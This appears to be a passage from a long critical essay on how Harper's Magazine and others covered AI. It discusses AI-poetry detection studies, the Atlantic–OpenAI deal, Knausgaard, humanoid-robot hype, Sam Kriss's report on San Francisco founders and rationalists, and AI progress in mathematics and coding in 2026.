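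The religious comparison suggests a motive. Some enthusiasts talk about immortality, and people who hope for it may accept risks that they would not take for profit. But the comparison doesn't show what the machines will do. Taken literally, it would favour the sceptics, who think superintelligence is a fairy tale for investors, because the altar carried nobody into the sky. Hinton's point about copying weights is much better evidence of danger, because it is true of software whatever its makers believe, and it means that destroying one computer may not stop a program.

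Labatut thinks superintelligence is less likely than AI's ordinary effects on work and culture, and perhaps impossible, but he calls the danger credible and doubts that anyone can manage or fully understand it. His firmest conclusions are political. He argues that people still have to decide what limits to place on AI, and that they should stop it from giving more and more power to the few who can build it. Neither conclusion depends on what he says about the Vedas. He also says we can never fully give ourselves over to beings that are neither alive nor conscious, "at least not yet", which allows that machines might become so, a possibility Ullman's argument about the body had ruled out. He ends with Herbert's commandment against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind, but offers it only as a warning to consider.

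### Dubreuil and the poetry tests

In "Metal Machine Music", Dubreuil asks whether AI can think creatively and whether people can. He ran a test at Cornell in which a chatbot and people produced poems in English, and readers guessed whether each poem came from a person or the chatbot. The podcast Keen On America, which interviewed him, calls the results surprising for anyone who assumes that people are more creative than machines. It does not give the number of readers or their scores.

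In *Humanities in the Time of AI*, Dubreuil (2025) explains his answer by distinguishing invention, which rearranges what people have already said, from creation, which comes out of contradictions and the limits of thought. A chatbot can write a repetitive paragraph or imitate Gertrude Stein's style, but creating that style is a different achievement. Most human thinking is routine too, and Dubreuil calls it "cognition", as opposed to the rare kind, "intellection". So when a machine passes for a poet, he lowers his estimate of ordinary human writing more than he raises his estimate of the machine. He also fears that people who let algorithms shape them are becoming easier to imitate.

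Other researchers have since run much larger tests than most literary critics could. The best known is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and the first five that ChatGPT-3.5 produced "in the style of" each poet. Each of 1,634 people then judged ten poems, half of them written by humans. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and the more confident readers did slightly worse still. The five poems that readers were least likely to call human were all by human poets.

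In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems on fourteen qualities. On a seven-point scale of overall quality, the AI poems scored about one point higher than the human ones. But poems scored 0.8 of a point lower when readers were told that AI, rather than a person, had written them. Porter and Machery suggest that readers expected AI poems to be bad, so they assumed a person had written the easy poems they enjoyed and took the human poems that puzzled them for machine-written nonsense.

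The computer scientist Ernest Davis downloaded the poems and was appalled. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) found hardly an original thought or phrase in all fifty. One copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the rest, 42 were in four-line stanzas, usually with the plainest rhymes, even when ChatGPT was supposed to be imitating Walt Whitman, who is famous for unrhymed verse. Davis's rule, which is right about 88 per cent of the time, attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. He expected that readers would also do very well if they first saw five examples of each kind.

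Davis wrote the rule after seeing the poems, and when he tried it on an anthology of 702 English poems, it wrongly attributed about a hundred of them to ChatGPT. Still, the rule shows that "indistinguishable" was the wrong word for poems that these readers failed to distinguish. Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* accuses Porter and Machery of treating poetry as a competition to win. The charge is fair to their title but harsh on the paper, which says that the difficult human poems reward study in a way that ChatGPT's may not.

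Davis was criticising an old model that had received a one-line request. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers developed a machine poet called Naomi Efron in a workshop, then asked 50 humanities students and graduates to judge six poems each. They called 54 per cent of the poems by established poets human, and 52 per cent of the machine's. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), sixteen people who knew English poetry recognised about 45 per cent of the AI poems and 42.5 per cent of the human ones. Three quarters of the poems were AI-generated, so anybody who answered "AI" every time would have been right far more often. Sixteen readers are too few to support the paper's claim of "absolute stylistic balance".

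Expert readers distinguish human writing from AI writing more clearly when the model has had little help. For *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five native speakers studying Korean literature ranked poems in sets of three by how naturally each read as a person's work. Out of a possible 80 points, human poems averaged 48.8, poems that GPT-5.2 wrote by default 26.2, and poems it wrote with guidance on form 45.0. The guided poems did not score significantly below the human ones, but five judges who often disagreed are not enough to show that the two are equal. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found a similar split in literary prose. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human passages for quality by odds of nearly eight to one,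 while other college-educated readers favoured the AI by 1.8 to one. When the models had trained on the books, readers preferred the AI passages.

Readers also keep making the mistake Porter and Machery described. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi and Scardapane (2026) gave Japanese haiku to university students in Tokyo. The students were more likely to think a haiku was human if they rated it highly for fluency or poetic quality, but high ratings did not predict whether they were right.

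All this supports Dubreuil's claim that machines can write passable verse. It is weaker evidence for his claim that human creativity is mostly routine, since the human poets in Porter and Machery's experiment included Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. If anything, the experiment showed routine in the readers. The Cornell test bears more directly on the claim about routine, because people and the machine did the same task.

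A guessing game cannot test the other half of Dubreuil's theory, because whether a poem has created a style depends on what other writers later do with it. A critic can therefore always decide afterwards that whatever a machine did must have been routine, much as Hapgood had proposed in The Atlantic decades earlier. Dubreuil's position is harder to defend in the sciences, where he says creation also happens. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for years, and they could not have done so by pastiche alone.

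### The Atlantic's logo

Good writing is worth money to AI companies if training on good books makes their models write better. In late May 2024 The Atlantic announced a "product and content partnership" with OpenAI. The cover of Harper's that October showed the logos of Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple, with The Atlantic's underneath. People wrote in to ask why, and Simon van Zuylen-Wood of New York magazine asked publicly.

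Harper's Magazine replied in a statement that The Atlantic was now "in effect, a subsidiary of Apple and a tool of OpenAI". The Emerson Collective, which owns The Atlantic, is the company of Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs. Apple itself does not own the magazine, so the first claim is a joke at best. The claim about OpenAI is more serious. According to the statement, the deal let ChatGPT mine every word The Atlantic publishes online and made the magazine "a premium news source within OpenAI". The editors compared this to Google's hold on search and Amazon's on books, since in each case one company comes to control how people reach what others have written.

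The cover story was Barry C. Lynn's "The Antitrust Revolution", a history of democracy's struggle with monopolies. Lynn does not discuss The Atlantic, so the accusation was the editors' own, but in support the statement quotes his argument that a publisher who accepts money from Google or Facebook will "think twice" before joining a fight against them. This can happen without anyone giving an order, which makes it hard to prove, and Harper's offered no example of an article that The Atlantic had softened or dropped.

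The Atlantic had criticised the industry before. Literary Hub quotes an Atlantic article in which Alex Reisner described AI as "powered by mass theft". In March 2025, well after the deal, the magazine published Reisner's investigation of a pirate library that Meta had used for training. This suggests that the deal did not stop The Atlantic from criticising AI companies in general, but an article mainly about Meta is weak evidence of how freely it would write about OpenAI. Harper's competes with The Atlantic for readers and had an obvious interest in embarrassing it. But Harper's had worried about conflicts of interest since at least its 1961 column on the People-Machine.

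### Knausgaard learns about computers

Karl Ove Knausgaard, the Norwegian author of the six-volume autobiographical novel *My Struggle*, wrote the June 2025 cover story, "The Reenchanted World". He complains that everything now reaches him as an image or as information, and that this makes the world thinner. In passages collected in oook.info's *Karl Ove Knausgaard*, he argues that knowledge can pass from one person to another, but an experience belongs to one time and place, so nobody can repeat or predict it. He thinks technology abolishes the unrepeatable and the unpredictable. He calls the trains, self-checkout machines and phones that talk to him "dead matter speaking with our voice".

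Some of this is overstated. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently twice, and forecasting the weather has not done away with it. The essay is better when Knausgaard criticizes himself for having lived among computers for decades without knowing what a computer was. Longreads' *The Reenchanted World* (2025) picked out the passage in which he remembers studying literature in the 1990s and pitying the science students, who he thought were fiddling with dead matter. He now sees that they were looking at nature, cutting into bodies or programming machines while he sat indoors decoding signs.

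So he asks James Bridle, a British artist and writer who can program. Bridle answers that computing is "just counting". A forecaster, for example, turns the temperatures of Europe's cities into numbers and calculates future temperatures from them. Bridle thinks computing seems mysterious partly because the people who sell it benefit from seeming powerful, and partly because schools don't teach people how to approach complex systems. Learning to code made Bridle feel competent, and Bridle says others visibly relax once they can see the limits of computing. Bridle also compares a digital computer to somebody who lives in a box and knows the world only from photographs, and warns that this limited view becomes dangerous when institutions act on the computer's output.

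This is good advice that would have helped with most of the machines in Knausgaard's house, but it helps less with a language model. Anyone can learn the multiplications and additions that produce the model's next word, but knowing them doesn't explain why billions of weights yield one answer rather than another. The engineers who trained the model often can't explain that either. Salesmanship accounts for part of the mystery, but not all of it would disappear if every company published everything.

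A hostile UnHerd review (2025) of Knausgaard's novel *The School of Night* credits him with insight into modern compulsions but complains that he can tell a story in only one way. *Large Language Muddle* (2025), an editorial in the magazine n+1 that Truthdig republished, makes a similar complaint about a whole genre, which it calls "the AI-and-I essay". The writer begins in alarm, cites figures about cheating students, tries a chatbot, is impressed, and concludes that at least we humans are fallible. The editorial asks whether "our worst qualities" are really the best we can do, and it says this praise of failure prepares readers to give in. Its examples come from The New Yorker and The New York Times, and it does not mention Harper's.

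Labatut does rather badly by this standard. He ends by taking refuge in imagination and in what a machine supposedly can't predict, although he at least asks for limits on the companies. Knausgaard is a mixed case. His unrepeatable experience resembles the finitude that the n+1 editors are tired of, but he responds to his anxiety by finding something out. The editors want writers to "disenchant AI", and Bridle does this for him by telling him that computing is definitely not a mystery. Dubreuil mostly meets the standard, since he blames people for being routine and does not console them for being flawed. The October cover exaggerates, but it is closest to what n+1 wants because it names an owner and a deal.

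The editors' own programme has problems too. They predicted that AI's progress would stall, and it has not. Their argument about who owns the machines and who profits does not depend on that forecast, but their practical advice does. They tell editors and teachers to refuse machine writing, to make people ashamed of using it, and to "develop an ear" for it, though they concede that recognising it will get harder as the systems improve. The poetry tests suggest that it is already very hard. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, readers who knew poetry attributed 46 of 80 human poems to a machine, so editors who trusted their ear would shame many writers who had not used AI.

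## Reports on robots and AI start-ups, late 2025 to 2026

The editors of n+1 had asked writers to disenchant AI, and the next two long pieces on the subject in Harper's tried to do that by visiting the people who sell it. In December 2025 James Vincent, a British technology journalist, wrote the cover story, *Kicking Robots*, about humanoid robots. In March 2026 Sam Kriss, a British essayist, wrote *Child's Play*, about young founders in San Francisco. Both writers thought the publicity far exceeded what the products could do, a judgement that has so far proved more accurate for robots than for software.

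### Vincent among the humanoids

Vincent begins by calling kicking robots "something of a pastime among roboticists". It is also a fair test, because a walking robot has to sense the push, calculate where its weight is going and get a foot there in time, and nobody can script the movement in advance.

Most people see humanoids only in films their makers release. Vincent toured the factories and met the machines, as he told the radio programme Science Friday in *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025). In *Human(oid) Potential*, Vincent and Sherrill discuss how companies ration access to a small number of machines and stage demonstrations for effect. The publicity includes robot fight clubs, muscled humanoids twitching on gantries and Chinese robots running half-marathons. At the Beijing race in April 2025, six of the 21 robots finished. Human handlers ran beside them, and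 the winner needed three battery changes.

A genuine film of a robot can still mislead. Suppose a robot folds a shirt successfully one time in five. If the company films twenty attempts, it has about a 99 per cent chance of recording at least one success. A viewer who sees only that take learns that the robot can fold a shirt, but not how often it does.

The viewer may not know who is controlling the robot either. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried Neo, a home robot from the Californian company 1X, in October 2025, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it during every chore. Putting three things in a dishwasher took five minutes. 1X is open about using human operators, who take over when Neo doesn't know how to do something, and the recordings help to train it. At first, a buyer would have a stranger doing the housework slowly by remote control.

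Vincent's best argument, in a passage quoted in Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025), is that a chatbot's errors usually do limited harm, but a robot butler that misunderstands a request for tea might pour boiling water into a baby's cup. Arithmetic supports his worry about robots, since one that gets each step right 99 times in 100 will finish a fifty-step chore without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time. That would be fine for a demonstration but far too unreliable for a kitchen. He is less convincing about chatbots, because a program that can send email, spend money or run commands on a computer can do a lot of damage without a body.

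Investors are funding robots that are not yet reliable. American robotics start-ups raised almost $2.8 billion of venture capital in 2025, roughly 65 times the 2020 figure of $42.6 million. Morgan Stanley forecasts cumulative sales of 900,000 humanoids by 2030 and more than a billion by 2050, which would require the total to double about every two years for twenty years. *My new neighbors are robots*, which cites Vincent on the gap between promises and technology, also cites a Barclays estimate of a $200 billion industry by 2035 "under the most optimistic scenarios". The article attributes the optimism to a large fall in the price of robot arms and legs over the past decade, and to investors' hope that the AI boom will supply the brains.

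Some of the robots do real work. Figure, another Californian company, reported in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours at BMW's factory in South Carolina. They loaded a little over one part a minute, doing a single task in a place that engineers had arranged for it. Since then companies have put humanoids to work handling airport baggage, sorting waste and directing traffic. The news also includes a robot that chased wild boar off the streets of Warsaw and one that Buddhists ordained as a monk. Walking is no longer the hard part, and the MIT laboratory run by Russ Tedrake, who co-led the project behind the latest version of the Atlas robot, has moved on from teaching robots to move to helping them understand their surroundings.

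Household robots are further behind. In July 2026 The New Yorker's *Robot Revolution* (2026) described Neo as one of a dozen humanoids "scheduled to hit the market". Before meeting Neo, the reporter had to cover a phone camera with a sticker and persuade 1X to drop a non-disclosure agreement. Vincent's account of the secrecy was therefore still accurate seven months later, and so was his main claim that companies were promising household servants they could not yet deliver.

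One reason for the delay is that language models learned from the vast amount of text people had already written, while no comparable record exists of physical skills, such as how hard to grip an egg. Companies have to collect that data, often by paying people to steer robots. This slows progress but doesn't limit how far it can go, and the money now going into robots pays for a lot of data collection.

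### Kriss, Cluely and "agency"

Kriss went to San Francisco in September 2025. His main subject is Chungin "Roy" Lee, who became known earlier that year, while a student at Columbia University, for a program that gave people answers during coding tests in job interviews. Lee used it in his own interviews and publicised the results, and Columbia suspended him. He then co-founded Cluely, which extended the idea to the rest of life under the slogan "cheat on everything". Cluely's program listened to a conversation, read the user's screen and suggested what to say, in a window that other people on a call could not see. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $15 million investment in the company in June 2025.

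Kriss writes that Cluely and Lee were controversial on purpose. The Information, a technology news site, highlighted his report that the parents of the inventor of this cheating tool founded a college-preparation agency.

People in San Francisco explain figures like Lee by their "agency", the quality of doing things without waiting for permission. Kriss, writing in the voice of a believer, says that AI may write code faster than you can but lacks the "unpleasant childhood experience" that makes a person ambitious, so people who drive through obstacles like bulldozers will own the future. The blog hsu.cy warns readers that the passage is sarcastic. Kriss's own view is that being highly agentic has less to do with getting things done than with "constantly chasing attention online".

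Lee's product, which Kriss describes as "a piece of software that told people what to do", seems at odds with the theory. If agency is the one thing AI cannot replace, Cluely's customers were paying to give theirs up.

Kriss also interviewed Eric Zhu, who had recently turned eighteen. Zhu ran his first business from a school bathroom, having told a counsellor that he had prostate trouble. He bought hall passes from drug dealers, spoke to a US senator on Zoom and built a $20 million venture fund. When Kriss asked why he had done this and his classmates had not, Zhu said he was bored, and that anyone could do it. His success is poor evidence for that, because Harper's would not have interviewed classmates who tried the same thing and failed.

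The other calls himself Donald Boat. He pestered Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, online until Altman bought him a gaming computer. Other people in technology followed Altman's lead and sent him things, because they did not want to miss out. Kriss calls this a "brutally simplified miniature" of venture capital. Boat told Kriss that he doesn't use the computer and thinks video games are a waste of time.

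Boat's donors differ from investors in that they got nothing back, whereas an investor gets a share of the company. But Boat's case does show how a reputation can grow without anybody checking it. If each donor relies on the one before, a hundred gifts contain no more information about Boat than the first did.

### The permanent underclass

The scramble for attention comes from fear as well as greed. Many of the people Kriss describes expect a "bifurcation event", after which a small overclass will own the AI and everyone else will belong to a "permanent underclass". They think it will be permanent because most people without property improve their position by working. If machines do the work more cheaply, employers will no longer need to bargain with anyone, and anyone not already rich never will be. On this view, a clever student is foolish to spend ten years mastering a subject.

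Kriss was accurate about what San Francisco believes. In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Sun (2026), who lives among the same researchers and founders, writes that most people she knows in the industry think "the median person is screwed" and have no idea what to do about it. She hears this from people who want AI to speed up and from people who fear it will kill everyone, on the left and the right. They may share this belief only because they all talk to each other.

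He concludes that it seems a bad idea for some of the richest people in the world to stop rewarding particular skills and reward people "simply for having agency". Some investors do this, and they have a reason. A fund that puts a million dollars into each of a hundred companies can lose everything it put into 99 of them and still triple its money if the last one grows three-hundredfold. Such a fund may reasonably prefer a notorious twenty-one-year-old to a competent one, but the public has to live with the other 99 companies too.

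The claim goes too far when applied to the whole industry. Sun also mentions young researchers on million-dollar salaries, which AI companies pay for a rare technical skill. Kriss chose founders who had already attracted attention online, so attention-seekers were bound to be common among them.

Readers raised this and other objections after ramimac (2026) posted *Child's Play* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The first person to reply worried that a society can survive a lot of hype but not a steady loss of mastery. Others doubted that anything had changed. One wrote that Thomas Edison was a showman too, and another remembered a school yearbook class in 1979 in which about three of the thirty pupils did all the work. A third said that complaints about the young are as old as humanity. Edison is a good example of how publicity and skill can go together, but the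 lamps he publicized worked.

One reader urged students not to believe a paragraph in which superhuman AI makes individual intelligence worthless and turns anybody who thinks for a living into "meat for the coltan mines". Somebody pointed out that Kriss was describing what people in San Francisco think, and the reader accepted the correction and admitted to feeling a bit foolish. The mistake was easy to make, because Kriss writes at length from other people's point of view before returning to his own.

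A commenter on Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Ideas Mocked Over Penchant for Favoring Young Entrepreneurs with 'Agency'* asked what a writer who had never run a lemonade stand could teach people with a record of success. But Kriss is asking whether these are the right people to reward, not giving business advice, and anyone who has to live with the results can ask that. Other commenters thought he had underrated luck, or that high-school dropouts with venture funds were a sign that the bubble was about to burst.

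### What Kriss made of the rationalists

Like Frank eleven years earlier, Kriss went to see the rationalists. He had dinner with Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and decided that Alexander could easily start a suicide cult if he wanted to. Kriss writes, in a paragraph quoted on the blog Delight Springs (2026), that rationalists think people must "abandon all existing modes of knowledge acquisition and start again from scratch". In his account, they chose to rebuild with Bayes's theorem and in the mid-2000s, "armed with the theorem", discovered that a rogue superintelligence might wipe out all life on the planet.

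Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. The magazine's fact-checker had asked him about the claim about starting from scratch, and he had said emphatically that it was untrue. The theorem supports his answer, because it starts from an earlier belief, and somebody who threw out everything would not have one.

For the same reason, nobody could have discovered the danger of AI with the theorem alone. Suppose two people agree that some piece of evidence is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. If one initially put the probability of danger at 1 per cent and the other at 50 per cent, they should now put it at about 9 and 91 per cent respectively. Both have applied the theorem correctly, but they still disagree because it doesn't supply a starting probability.

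Kriss also gets the order of events wrong. Yudkowsky was writing about how to make AI friendly several years before he began the posts on reasoning that created the movement. And AI has not been every rationalist's "overriding concern ever since". LessWrong's readers ranked AI third among possible catastrophes in the 2013 survey that Frank used.

Alexander's other complaints were smaller. He said the "acolytes" at dinner were his friends and, in one case, his wife. Kriss describes him fetching more crackers and murmuring that now there will be crackers and everyone will be happy. Alexander was almost sure he had said this to his two-year-old, though Kriss remembered it differently. Rationalists had complained about similar details in Frank's report. But Alexander called Kriss's report "basically fine", and when his readers got angry on his behalf, he told them he "actually liked it", in a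 post that Scene Wiki's *Publications* preserves.

At the dinner, Alexander told Kriss that rationalists, in theory, hate the AI companies and regard them as evil, because they may be destroying the world. But he said that many of the people in these companies had gone into the business because they trusted nobody else with superintelligence. They may each have been right to distrust the others, but every cautious person who starts a company for this reason adds a competitor to the race and leaves the existing companies less time to be careful.

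Kriss adds that the whole industry is essentially an outgrowth of Alexander's comment section. That can't be literally true, since DeepMind dates from 2010 and Alexander started his first well-known blog in 2013. But there is a real connection, and Kriss is right that it's ironic. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building general AI, helped DeepMind to find money and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

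### Chatbots, weak tools and hyped companies

Kriss also judged in September 2025 that AI was hitting a wall. Alexander had explained to him some of the difficulties with AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one). Alexander did not share Kriss's conclusion and later worried that readers would think he did. Will Stephenson's interview with Kriss for the magazine presented much the same view as the report, that AI had so far mostly produced chatbots, weak tools and hyped companies.

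By late 2026 this was badly out of date. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns long lists of rules about pairs of unknowns, in which the value of one unknown fixes the value of the other. If some set of values obeys every rule, a computer can easily find such a set by guessing one value, using the rules to work out the rest, and trying another guess if they clash. Khot conjectured that allowing a little error makes the problem hard. Specifically, for any small fraction ε, if each unknown has enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell a list in which some set of values obeys at least 1 − ε of the rules from a list in which no set obeys more than ε of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

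The result also implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes the proof and quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that its construction is completely new. OpenAI also published a version of the proof that a computer can check.

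Ordinary programming has changed just as much. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) that Anthropic had given the figure in a securities filing. In the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Quantity is a crude measure, since 45 times as much code does not make the software 45 times better. But the engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing the work, which they could not do if the tools were weak.

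Kriss's summary of the technology is wrong, but he spent most of his 9,000 words on start-up culture, and his account of that can still be right. A proof in complexity theory does not make Cluely's cheating app more valuable, and investors did give money to people for being conspicuous.

The technology changes how the portrait reads. In his subtitle, Kriss predicts "the end of thinking", which weak tools could hardly bring about. If AI had stalled in 2025, the young people of San Francisco would have been ruining their education over a fantasy. Because it kept improving, their fear of losing their place in the economy looks more reasonable and their faith in agency less reasonable. AI agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, without the drive that some people get from an unpleasant childhood.

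Harper's returned to the industry in its June 2026 issue with a piece on "the data-center divide" by Andrew Cockburn, its Washington editor. Data centres are the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, and their neighbours mostly argue about electricity, water and land. People can take a side in those arguments without deciding how intelligent AI is.
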